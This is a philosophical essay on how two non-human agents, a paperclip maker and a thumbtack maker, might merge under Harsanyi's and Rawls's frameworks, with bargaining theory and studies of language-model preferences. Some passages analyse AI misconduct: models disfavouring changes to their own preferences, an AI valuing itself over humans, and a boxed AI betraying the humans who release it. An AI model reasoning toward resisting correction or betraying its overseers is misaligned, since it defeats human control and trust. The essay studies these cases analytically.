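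The same kind of reluctance causes less trouble when the odds are known but the parties are unsure about their own aims. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study this case in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*. P might be unsure, for example, whether a bent paperclip counts, and so have two possible utility functions. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if the group respects shared reluctance, then for every combination of the parties' possible utility functions, the group's own possible utility functions must include some weighted sum of them. Respecting shared reluctance adds to ordinary unanimity without weakening it, so it offers no way to rule out the bet on the star.

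Other economists keep the full ex-ante Pareto condition. In an earlier version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) cite Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont, who reject combining beliefs and utilities separately. Sprumont's rules combine the parties' overall preferences directly, so the group no longer maximises expected utility. Critch and Russell's successor similarly gives up having a single forecast.

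### Which beliefs to use behind the veil

An impartial chooser with an even chance of being P or T could adopt each agent's forecast along with its preferences, as Berens and Chochua's observer does. In the simplest case, the chooser values the bet at ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8 and the fixed-weight deal at 0.55, so it accepts the bet. Critch's theorem with equal starting weights gives the same result.

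*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* makes the similarity clear by interpreting the successor as acting as if a hidden coin toss had placed it in one of two worlds. In one, P's beliefs are correct and only paperclips matter, and in the other, T's beliefs are correct and only thumbtacks matter. An explosion is evidence for the paperclip world. Critch calls the coin a fiction, and the analogy is just as strange behind the veil, where the star's explosion would raise the chooser's probability of being P from 50% to 75%.

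A chooser that makes its own forecast reaches the opposite conclusion. If it gives the explosion a probability of *q*, the bet is worth ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is 0.5 whatever *q* is, so the chooser prefers the fixed-weight deal, which is worth 0.55. In this case the chooser doesn't need to decide which agent's forecast is better, only whether to use one forecast or two.

Harsanyi adopts each individual's preferences because they are the standard for that individual's welfare, but this reason doesn't extend easily to beliefs. No fact about the universe could show that T is mistaken to want thumbtacks, but facts can show that its forecasts are poor. Rawls avoids the question because his parties know only general facts, so they have no private forecasts to bet on. A party that used the maximin rule would refuse the bet anyway, since the loser gets nothing.

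The best choice seems to depend on why the agents disagree. If P and T have seen different evidence, they should pool it first, and a successor that holds both agents' records has little reason to keep using two forecasts. If they have the same evidence but disagree because they started from different assumptions, an impartial chooser may have no neutral forecast to use. The case for letting each agent rely on its own beliefs is strongest here. But if the chooser still insists on a single forecast, T will ask to replace the fixed weights with the bet once the veil lifts, and P will have no reason of its own to refuse.

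## Does either framework fit agents that are not human?

Harsanyi and Rawls both wrote about people. Harsanyi's observer imagines being each party and judges how much success matters to that party, while Rawls's parties represent citizens who will share a set of institutions for life. An AI agent that makes paperclips is not a citizen, and it may have no feelings for Harsanyi's observer to imagine.

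### Imagining being a paperclip maker

Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, describes a family with one nut left. To decide who needs it most, we put ourselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes, upbringing and character, and ask how much satisfaction we would get. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, under which we may assume that other people's basic reactions are much like ours once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and so on. For example, someone who hates fish may assume that a fish lover enjoys a fish dinner about as much as they enjoy a dinner they like.

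Harsanyi admits that no observation could confirm his similarity postulate, because nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. But he thinks it would be arbitrary to suppose hidden differences between people who behave alike. We rely on the same postulate whenever we assume that other people are conscious, since a world in which everyone else was a mindless robot would look exactly like ours. He concludes that someone who grants that other people have feelings can't consistently refuse to compare how strong those feelings are.

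This defence works only for beings that resemble us. Harsanyi says we have no justification for treating somebody who looks human as an unfeeling robot until the evidence is overwhelming. The evidence that P is a machine is overwhelming from the start. This removes the reason for assuming that P's inner life, if it has one, works like ours, though it doesn't prove that P feels nothing.

In principle, the laws of psychology would let every observer calculate the same level of satisfaction for a given person. But Harsanyi (2008) admits in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we know those laws poorly and should expect mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, and that some comparisons may be impossible. For example, admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art say they greatly enjoy it, and an outsider who sees nothing in it may be unable to tell whether they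 are deceiving themselves. This doesn't trouble Harsanyi much because few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, but the merger weights for P and T do depend on such a case.

The postulate can still help if the two agents resemble each other. Suppose one company trained P and T with the same program on the same data, and they differ only in the setting for which object to count. It would then be arbitrary to suppose that total success matters more to one than to the other, so their spans are equal and the weights are 50-50. This doesn't require imagining what it is like to be either agent. In Alexander's story, though, humans built one agent and aliens built the other, and no such symmetry exists.

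Maximin over utilities faces the same difficulty, because it compares how well off the agents are. Harsanyi shows that, with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, anyone who can compare levels can also compare differences. If P at 0.2 is as well off as T at 0.3, and P at 0.8 is as well off as T at 0.7, then a gain of 0.6 for P equals a gain of 0.4 for T. These comparisons fix the relative units of the two agents' utilities, so the utilities can be added. Anyone who thinks P and T are too alien for their utilities to be added must therefore also think they are too alien for maximin over utilities.

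### An observer with no preferences of its own

If imagining being P means entering P's state of mind, then an observer who managed it would no longer be the one judging, as critics have objected since the early 1960s. The observer would want paperclips everywhere and have no view about T. On Mongin's reading of Harsanyi, the observer instead works out, from the causes of P's preferences, what anyone subject to those causes would prefer, and can do so without caring about paperclips. This is probably easier to do for P than for a human, since the cause of P's preferences might be a few lines of code.

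But this method yields only P's ranking and T's ranking. The observer must also say whether it would rather be P among paperclips or T among thumbtacks, and by how much, and those are preferences of its own. If we remove them too, the spans could have any positive values. The observer can then prefer one outcome to another only if it is better for one agent and no worse for the other, because only then is it better whatever the spans are. This is the Pareto principle, which can be applied without a veil of ignorance. The observer would choose 9/17 each over halving the regions, but it could not choose between 9/17 each and (0.9, 0.2), or between either of them and thumbtacks everywhere.

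The spans have to come from something else, and one participant in an online debate about the veil argues that they will come from the modeller's own viewpoint. On this view, the veil looks neutral only because our own perspective is so familiar that we don't notice using it. People and machines are physical systems, and describing one as having a utility function is a modelling choice. Several models may fit the same behaviour. We would like to pick the simplest, but which one is simplest depends on the language we write them in, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs the descriptions. So two people may never agree about what a system really wants.

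For example, suppose P has a counter that registers each paperclip it makes. P's past behaviour fits a desire for paperclips and a desire for a high number on the counter equally well. On the second model, the successor could set the counter to its maximum using almost no resources, use both regions for thumbtacks, and claim an outcome of (1, 1). On the first model, the outcome would be (0, 1). T has every reason to favour the second model. The veil hides which agent the chooser is, but it doesn't determine which model of P the chooser should use. The same participant worries that an agent could exploit this by adopting modelling assumptions that only an agent like itself would endorse, and so recognise itself behind the veil.

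The objection also applies to the similarity postulate, because Harsanyi defends the postulate by comparing it to simplicity and parsimony in science. The objection matters less if each agent has an explicit objective that the other can read, since the code would show whether P's goal refers to paperclips or to the counter. It matters much more for systems whose aims we have to infer from their behavior.

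### Preferences or welfare

Harsanyi adds up the satisfaction of preferences. He rejected the older version of utilitarianism that counts pleasure and pain, because people want other things too. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, cares more about the friend's pleasure than their own. Since he took an individual's own preferences as the standard of what is good for it, P's wish for paperclips counts whether or not P feels anything.

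Harsanyi made two exceptions in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. One replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned as carefully as possible. This removes mistakes, but a fully informed P would still want paperclips. The other excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice because, he argued, goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. If T wanted thumbtacks partly to spite P, that part would not count. But an agent that would melt down a hospital for wire bears the patients no malice, because it doesn't care about them at all. The exception for human vices doesn't cover this indifference, which is the danger people usually associate with a paperclip maker.

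His case for using von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities has a similar gap. He thought willingness to take risks shows how strongly people feel, and gave the example of someone who risks their life escaping a despotic government to get a university education. But P would risk its own destruction for a slight rise in the expected number of paperclips because it values its existence only as a means of making them, so its willingness to take risks doesn't show intense feeling.

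In the same online debate, another participant objected to describing a utilitarian as someone who wants to satisfy everyone's goals, since philosophers usually have welfare in mind. If someone kicks a puppy and I never find out, my goals are less satisfied but my life is arguably no worse. The objector doubted that most utilitarians would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of all agents were paperclip makers, setting aside strategic reasons for cooperating with them. The author agreed that he had meant preferences, but wasn't sure that anyone can cleanly set strategic reasons aside.

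The objector replied by describing two worlds. In both, 99.99% of agents are paperclip makers without feelings. In one world every agent has equal bargaining power, and in the other the paperclip makers are locked in a box. Many people would see a reason to make paperclips only in the first world, if in either. But if the boxed agents felt really sad about the shortage of paperclips, the objector would care about that too.

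The cases distinguish three things a weight could measure. The table shows the total weight on paperclips if each agent counts equally and all spans are equal.

| What the weights measure | No feelings, equal power | No feelings, boxed | Sad, boxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| preferences | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| welfare | 0 | 0 | above 0, depending on how sad they are |
| bargaining power | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |

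If neither P nor T can feel anything, a chooser who counts welfare has nothing to add up, and the merger matters only through its effects on others. If the chooser is unsure, it could multiply each agent's utility by the probability that the agent is sentient. Assuming success would matter equally to both agents if they were sentient, the chooser then selects (0.9, 0.2) only if T's probability is between 1/2 and 9/8 of P's. With probabilities of 30% for P and 10% for T, the chooser selects paperclips everywhere.

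P and T have no reason to use the welfare version, since they care about paperclips and thumbtacks, not about how anyone feels. Preferences are also easier to measure, because choices between gambles reveal them, while nobody has a comparable method for measuring pleasure. But a human asked to endorse the merger as morally good has little reason to accept weights that count only preferences if they think morality concerns welfare.

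### What Rawls's parties have that these agents may lack

Rawls's theory is about moral persons, who have two capacities. They can form, revise and pursue a view of the good life, and they have a sense of justice, meaning they can act on fair principles even when doing so doesn't benefit them. P has an aim but won't willingly revise it, because it would make fewer paperclips if it wanted something else. Part of Rawls's case for liberty of conscience is that people may change their minds about what is worth pursuing, and that part doesn't apply to P.

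Some existing systems show a faint version of the same reluctance. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models, the systems behind chatbots, to compare possible futures, including some in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more strongly larger models held a preference, the lower they rated futures in which it had reversed. The researchers note that this is not evidence that models actively resist such changes.

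An agent without a sense of justice keeps an agreement only while doing so serves its objectives. This undermines Rawls's argument about stability, which relies on people growing attached to institutions that treat them fairly. A merger can make up for the missing motive, since the successor will follow whatever objective the agents gave it. That may be more reliable than human loyalty. However, it gives a stronger agent no reason to prefer fair terms when the agents negotiate the merger.

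Rawls also assumes moderate scarcity. If resources were abundant, people would not need principles of justice, and if they were far too scarce, cooperation would break down. P and T meet this condition only in part. Both gain from cooperating, because each has a region that suits it better, but an agent that values each additional paperclip equally will never have enough, however many resources the universe contains.

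The assumption that nobody can dominate everybody else may not hold for AI agents. Two agents are roughly equal if one would win a war against the other with probability 60%, but not if the probability is 99.9%. Behind the veil, learning that such gaps exist should make each party want a guaranteed minimum more, since it might turn out to be the weak one. Once the veil lifts, the same gap removes the strong party's self-interested reason to honour the guarantee.

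Only a fairly small part of Rawls's argument still applies to P and T. The two agents can ignore how strong each of them is, start from equal shares, and ask whether each gains from moving away from equality.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment also changes if an agent can edit its own preferences. His parties reject the principle of utility partly because the losers could not willingly keep to it. But T could accept an outcome that leaves it with nothing and then rewrite itself to be content. If every party can make itself keep any agreement, the strains of commitment no longer give a reason to reject one.

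T has to decide on the edit using its present preferences, though. Once edited to be content without thumbtacks, T will not make any, so it will agree to the edit only if the whole deal is better by those preferences than refusing. As with handing resources to a successor, the strain comes before T commits.

Editing also makes it unclear which preferences should count. If T rewrote itself to want paperclips, then paperclips everywhere would fully satisfy both agents. So a rule that counts the preferences agents have after the merger would recommend converting whichever agent is easier to edit. To prevent this, Harsanyi's observer and a chooser who uses maximin would both have to judge outcomes by the preferences the parties had before the choice.

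### Who is behind the veil?

Harsanyi's observer needs a probability for each identity it might have, and an AI can change these probabilities by copying itself. If the observer gives each agent equal probability, it chooses (0.9, 0.2) when there is one P and one T. If T makes one copy of itself, the chance of being P falls to 1/3 and the observer chooses thumbtacks everywhere. P can reverse this by making five copies of itself, which raises its chance to 3/4, and the two could go on like this until copying used up the resources they were negotiating over. Copying doesn't affect maximin over utilities, because a copy of T is exactly as well off as T and so adds no new position to consider.

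Humans affected by the merger might belong on the list too. Suppose a tenth of region 1 would satisfy them completely, and their utility rises in proportion to their share up to that point. With equal weights on P, T and the humans, the successor gives the humans their whole tenth (utility 1), P the rest of region 1 (0.81), and T region 2 (0.2). Maximin gives everyone a utility of about 0.51, so the humans get only about half of that tenth. The sum treats them better here because a small share is enough to satisfy them.

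Under the sum, however, the humans lose their tenth if the observer counts individuals and paperclip makers outnumber humans by more than about eleven to one. For eight billion people, that means roughly 90 billion copies, which might not be many for software. Under maximin, no number of copies would reduce the humans' share.

Possible agents raise a different problem, because their number depends on what the successor does. Harsanyi thought that average utility gave far better results than total utility on questions of population. If a successor that had achieved (0.9, 0.2) could create a million new agents with a utility of 0.3 each, the total would rise by 300,000, but the average would fall from 0.55 to about 0.3. Maximising average utility would still favour creating agents whose utility was above the existing average.

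Maximin is much more sensitive to who is on the list. If we include a merely possible agent that wants only staples, every outcome without staples scores zero, so the successor must set aside material for them. The same is true of an agent that wants only buttons, and there is no obvious limit to how many such agents we could add. An observer with probabilities can give each of them a tiny chance and mostly ignore them. Because maximin needs only the list, agents can't gain weight by copying themselves, but its sensitivity to imagined agents is a serious weakness.

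Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that once AI agents have lasting goals of their own, a veil would have to hide whether the chooser is human or artificial. But he distinguishes having an objective from having an interest, and holds that human welfare should come first until there are stronger grounds for giving AI systems moral standing. Neither Harsanyi's decision rule nor maximin can settle whether AI systems should have that standing, because each takes the list of parties as given.

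### Do language models have utility functions?

Researchers can test whether language models have the consistent preferences that Harsanyi's theorems require. Mazeika and colleagues showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 short descriptions such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which one each model preferred. They presented every pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a utility to each outcome.

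The preferences became more consistent as the models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced a cycle of preferences. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, a property that both of Harsanyi's theorems require. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

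Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A successor that gave GPT-4o's preferences their full weight would inherit those trade-offs.

Pooling answers from the two orders can hide inconsistency, since a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) later reported that models are consistent about economic content but sensitive to an option's position and to the other options available. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem that set individual risk against the interest of the group. They chose the same option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% of the time under a logically equivalent one.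 Anyone extracting a utility function from such a system would have to decide which wording reveals its preferences, which is the modelling problem again.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested what models do as well as what they say they prefer. They made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The choices included 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of professional tasks. After the researchers estimated and removed large position biases in several models, more capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the kind of thing they wrote when free to write anything, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues also cite a concurrent study that found only moderate coherence.

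The sharpest challenge comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first confirmed that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, across seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their piece won a competition. The outcome was one that the model had ranked either high or low, and other models judged the writing without knowing which.

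| What the prompts varied | How often judges preferred the first version |
| --- | --- |
| high-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| strong plea for effort or none | 76.8% |
| harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The harmful outcomes did make the models' work worse, so the models were not ignoring the stated consequences altogether, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The rankings could still be meaningful, since a model could have real preferences that don't affect how well it writes. But P's utility function matters to T because P acts on it, and in these models the ranking that researchers can measure may not drive behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe models' actions much better than stated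 ones.

Consistency therefore seems to increase with capability, at least when researchers average over wording and order. This somewhat supports treating future systems as having utility functions, but it is much weaker support for basing a merger on the functions we could extract today.

### How language models divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 a set of problems that earlier researchers had given to people. The task in each problem is to find the fairest division of a few indivisible goods, and each model answered every problem 100 times. In the paper's example, the first person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

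| Division | Utilities | Principle it satisfies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| third good to the first person, first good to the second, second good discarded | (35, 35) | equality |
| first good to the first person, the rest to the second | (45, 65) | maximin |
| second good to the second person, the rest to the first | (80, 40) | largest sum |

People often try to minimise inequality in such problems, even though the equal division here wastes a good and leaves both people worse off than maximin does. The models rarely chose equality unless the division was also envy-free, meaning that nobody preferred anyone else's share. They considered maximin mainly when envy-freeness didn't settle the choice. When the instructions didn't ask for fairness, they maximised the sum.

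However, their behaviour depended on the form of the question. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equality when they picked from a menu of divisions. All four models also changed their answers when the prompt made them one of the recipients, so a model that is impartial between others may not be impartial when it has a stake in the outcome. The people's answers did not change significantly.

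None of these problems uses a veil of ignorance. Neuman proposes one for language models. Rawls's parties become impartial by forgetting who they are, and Neuman thinks a model might approach impartiality from the opposite direction, because it has absorbed descriptions of a great many identities and has none of its own. The abstract of his draft describes data comparing humans with models before and after fine-tuning, but the draft contains a design and no results.

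In the design, a model judges social arrangements first with no assigned identity, then with one, such as rich or poor, and finally without knowing which position it will occupy. Another version gives it an equal chance of being each person, and a further one gives it chances that match the size of each group. Fictional groups called Orins, Belans and Taves would keep it from repeating familiar opinions about real ones. Neuman also wants to compare models before and after the training that makes them polite and helpful, since a model might favour the worst-off only because its trainers rewarded answers that sound fair.

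The versions that state the chances could help distinguish Harsanyi's reasoning from maximin. If a group grows from a tenth of the population to half, a model that maximises expected utility should give its interests more weight, while a model that uses maximin should choose as before. The result would apply to a model advising on other people's affairs. Neuman warns that such a model's impartiality may depend on having nothing at stake, and that an agent with a lasting role and goals could become an interested party itself.

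## Why would an agent that knows who it is accept the result?

When P and T negotiate a value handshake, each knows what it wants and roughly how a war would end, so they aren't behind a veil of ignorance. Each compares every proposal with what it could get by refusing. If either would rather fight than accept an outcome, they won't agree to it, even if an impartial chooser would pick it.

### When war is the alternative

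Suppose P would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take both regions, and the fighting would destroy nothing. Refusing a deal is then worth 0.6 to P and 0.4 to T. With equal spans, Harsanyi's observer chose (0.9, 0.2), which gives T half of what it expects from war, so T refuses. Maximin over utilities gives each agent about 0.53, so P refuses.

Matching the weights to the odds of winning doesn't help, because weights of 60-40 also lead to (0.9, 0.2). Apart from ties, every choice of weights leaves one agent with less than it expects from war.

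Some outcomes do suit both agents. If P gets 0.6, T can get about 0.47, and if T gets 0.4, P can get 0.675. Both agents prefer any point on the frontier between these two to war. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over the fallback, lies in the middle, at about (0.64, 0.43). It gives P 17/24 of region 1, and T the rest of region 1 and all of region 2. The agents could get the same result on average with a lottery that picks equal weights with probability 17/24 and 40-60 weights otherwise.

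Each agent gains less than 0.04 from this deal, so a small disagreement about the odds can prevent it. If P thinks it would win with probability 0.7 while T still puts its own chance at 0.4, P will demand at least 0.7. That would leave T with about 0.38, so they fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational states go to war instead of bargaining essentially because each side has private information or because they can't commit to a deal. Two AIs might get round the first problem by simulating the war and binding themselves to accept the result. But an agent that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength may lose the advantage the weapon gave it.

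War usually destroys something, which leaves more room for a deal. The table shows what happens if fighting would destroy a given share of what the winner takes.

| Share destroyed | Fallback (P, T) | Deal at (0.9, 0.2) | Deal at (0.53, 0.53) | Nash solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0.6, 0.4) | T refuses | P refuses | (0.64, 0.43) |
| 20% | (0.48, 0.32) | T refuses | both accept | (0.62, 0.45) |
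| 60% | (0.24, 0.16) | both accept | both accept | (0.59, 0.47) |

P prefers the equal outcome to war if fighting would destroy more than 2/17 of the prize, or about 12%. T prefers (0.9, 0.2) to war if it would destroy more than half. A destructive enough war therefore makes both impartial outcomes acceptable, but it doesn't give the agents a reason to choose either. P would still push for more than 0.53, and T for more than 0.2.

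War may also hurt one agent more than the other, and an agent can try to arrange that. Suppose T could bind itself to ruin both regions whenever it was losing. P would then expect nothing from war and T would still expect 0.4, so the Nash solution would move to about (0.34, 0.70), giving the weaker agent the larger share. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example with two players who would get 3 each if both did what was best for themselves. One threatens an action that would reduce its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. Bargaining under that threat gives the threatened player 2.5, less than it would get without bargaining. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, in which case the threat shouldn't count as the fallback. But the agents could still dispute the fallback, since T can describe its plan to ruin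 the regions as an ordinary way of fighting.

### Keeping to an earlier policy

An agent that knows its position might still accept an impartial deal if it keeps to policies it would have chosen before learning that position. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. It picks a plan for every situation it might face, as if it didn't yet know which one is real, and then carries it out.

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging. In the LessWrong version, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Should you pay?

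Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. After tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. Someone who had known about the game in advance could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused to pay. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* rules this out, because you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

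In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 richer, and people who refuse get nothing. This is a stronger argument for the updateless policy, since people who follow it never lose money. But a merger is more like the original game, because an agent that accepts a bad position does end up worse off.

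Oesterheld applies the idea to merger weights using an example in which a machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each agent will learn the flavour and be able to press only one of two buttons. The first gives the agent some cake, and the second gives the other agent 20% more. We can count the smaller amount as one cake and value a cake at 2 for the agent that prefers its flavour and 1 for the other.

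| When the agents agree | What they do if the cake is vanilla | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average over both flavours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| today, on equal weights | all the cake goes to agent 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 each |
| tomorrow, once they know the flavour | each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 each |
| never | each keeps its own | 1 | 2 | 1.5 each |

Both agents do best, on average, if they settle the weights now. Whoever turns out to be unlucky will later want to reopen the agreement, so Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit before they encounter information that could shift the weights.

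P and T could be in the same position. Suppose they are equally strong and don't yet know whether region 1 will suit paperclips or thumbtacks better. Equal weights then give each agent an equal chance of 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. If they wait to bargain until they know, each gets about 0.53. An updateless T that started out not knowing would still accept 0.2 if the region turned out to suit paperclips.

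This veil hides only a fact about the regions, whereas Harsanyi's observer doesn't know what it wants. T wanted thumbtacks all along, and P always knew that it wanted paperclips, so no earlier P could have chosen the impartial policy that Harsanyi describes. The updateless argument would have to start from a standpoint that nobody has occupied, and it's unclear why a choice made there should matter to P. P would also have promised to leave region 2 empty if somebody had offered it a galaxy, but nobody did, and that hypothetical promise gives P no reason to leave the region empty.

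Suppose the agents go back only to the point before they knew which of them would be stronger. They may really have been in that position, but it doesn't lead them to protect the weaker agent. If P bargains after finding out, it gets about 0.64 when it is strong and 0.425 when it is weak, an average of 0.53. The equal outcome gives it the same to within 0.002. Most people would put a high value on insurance against being weak, but it is worth nothing to an agent that values every extra paperclip as much as the last.

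The argument also requires both agents to reason from the same starting point, because different starting points give different policies. T would prefer one at which neither agent knew who was stronger and region 1's yields were still uncertain, while P might choose one at which it already knew that it was strong. P also needs a reason to believe that a stronger T would have kept the same policy. In the mugging, Omega's prediction ensures that a payer would have been rewarded, but P could get similar assurance about T only by reliably reading T's code.

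### Agents that reason alike

Oesterheld's main argument doesn't require an earlier standpoint. It builds on a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives every other participant $2, and answering D gives yourself $5. Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by answering D, but each participant gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. If the participants think very alike, your choosing C is strong evidence that the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

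In a large enough universe, many civilisations probably contain agents that reason like P, some of which want thumbtacks. If P treats T generously, P has evidence that strong thumbtack makers elsewhere are treating weak paperclip makers generously. This gives P a reason to be generous even if T can do nothing in return.

Oesterheld argues that the agents should also give up any bias towards their own aims. Suppose P and a distant T each give their own objective a weight of 0.6 and the other's a weight of 0.4, and each can either gain 1 for itself or give the other 1.4. Each takes the 1, because it values that at 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the gift at 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. If they had used equal weights, both would have given, and each would have had 1.4.

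But impartial weights need not be Harsanyi's. Oesterheld considers the original position as an argument for equal weights, and thinks it appeals especially to updateless agents. He rejects the usual way of defining equal weights, which puts each agent's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, because it can leave some agents with no reason to join. If a millionaire and a beggar with different aims adopt equal weights, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's aims and gets little back. Oesterheld provisionally suggests choosing weights that give every party the same expected gain from the deal. For P and T, with a costless war as the fallback, equal gains on scales from 0 to 1 lead to about (0.635, 0.435), which is almost exactly the Nash solution and preserves the stronger agent's advantage.

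Treutlein builds a formal model of the same idea. He proves that if the frontiers are smooth, cooperators who maximise different weighted sums miss out on some of the possible gains. Where the frontier has corners, as in the two regions, small differences in weights can be harmless. The proof doesn't determine which weights to use.

He also shows that putting utilities on a common scale can leave an agent worse off than with no deal. In his example, the first agent can give up 1 so that the second gains 3, and the second has nothing to offer in return because it is already doing what suits them both. Once the variances of their utilities are equalised, the sum is largest when the first agent makes this sacrifice. An impartial observer would approve, but the first agent would not. Treutlein thinks this holds even for updateless agents, because a trade must look worthwhile on whatever beliefs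 they start from.

For this reason, he prefers a bargaining rule. He suggests that agents who can't communicate could converge on the Nash solution, because it follows from simple conditions that many of them would discover. This is a guess about how distant minds think, and he concedes that economists may favour the Nash solution partly because it came first and has a famous name.

Similar reasoning alone doesn't determine which deal the agents reach. Treutlein proves that agents with suitable beliefs about how their choices are connected could settle on any outcome that everyone prefers to acting alone. In the war example, these outcomes include every point from (0.6, 0.47) to (0.675, 0.4), but not (0.9, 0.2) or the equal outcome. The gains also depend on how likely each agent thinks it is that the other kind exists. If the value of resources grows with their square root, halving that probability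 cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

With more than two agents, some may do better without the others. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three agents can secure 3 by acting alone, while the first two can get 5 each by cooperating. The Nash solution for all three gives those two about 4.3 each and the third about 5.7, even though the third can do very little for anyone else. The first two would rather leave it out and get 5. Agents behind a veil of ignorance would include the third, but the first two have no incentive to include it once they know who they are, and it needs their cooperation.

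It is doubtful whether any of this applies to P and T when they meet. Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, who can observe each other and make ordinary agreements, as P and T can. P and T also may not reason alike at all, since in Alexander's story humans built one and aliens built the other.

### Terms that known parties would sign

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that agents should bargain with full knowledge of who they are. He tried to derive morality from the self-interest of agents who may care nothing for one another. They would accept limits on pursuing their own aims because others can often tell who keeps agreements and refuse to cooperate with those who don't. On this view, P has no reason to honour terms that suit someone who might have been T, since P would never have agreed to them.

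Gauthier didn't treat war as the fallback, however. He required bargainers not to have improved their own position by worsening anyone else's, compared with how things would have been if they had never interacted. This is meant to stop the strong from profiting from conquest or threats, but it may not help T. If T didn't exist, P could use both regions, so taking everything leaves P no better off than it would be without T. Gauthier also needs to explain why agents who care only about their own aims would respect the restriction.

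His own bargain is also hypothetical, so it faces some of the same criticism as the veil. He replied that keeping to such terms brings a society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That would appeal to someone who values voluntary association, but a paperclip maker may not. The difficulty disappears if P and T actually negotiate and sign, because they are then bound by terms they accepted.

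Weak agents still fare badly. If T's chance of winning a costless war were one in a thousand, the Nash solution would give it about 0.0015. An agent with no power and nothing to trade would get nothing, however much it could suffer. This makes Gauthier's theory harsh as an account of morality, but also a plausible guide to what a strong agent without moral feelings would do.

Updateless or superrational reasoning doesn't make an agent generous, though some people hope it would lead a superintelligent AI to leave humanity a few stars. An agent that reasons this way cooperates only when the other side's choice depends on its own, and takes advantage of anyone who would cooperate regardless. Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants to make paperclips, and they release it because they think there is a 50% chance that it will hand over half the universe. They would also release an AI that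 intended to betray them, because they can't tell the difference, and that AI would end up with twice as many paperclips. The AI does better by keeping the bargain only if the people could have read in its code what it would do long afterwards. Anyone who can do that could probably build an AI that shares without a bargain.

This objection is weaker for P and T if they can inspect each other's code or jointly check the successor's. But an honest check only ensures that each agent gets what they agreed on. It gives P no reason to agree to give T more than T could otherwise extract.

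### A test of fairness or a forecast

Neither Harsanyi nor Rawls claimed that selfish people who know their positions would volunteer for the impartial outcome. Harsanyi wanted to describe what makes a judgement moral rather than merely self-interested, and Rawls wanted principles that free and equal citizens could justify to one another. So P's refusal of the equal outcome isn't evidence against either of them, just as a landlord's opposition to rent control doesn't show that rent control is unfair.

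A forecast has to be based on what the agents know and can do. For a costless war with known odds, it would put P between 0.6 and 0.675. An outsider who thinks that T deserves 0.53 would be making a claim about what should happen rather than a forecast. The outsider could act on that view by changing T's alternatives, for example by promising to help defend T. If outside help gave T an even chance in the war, the Nash solution would be about (0.53, 0.53), and P would accept it for its own reasons.

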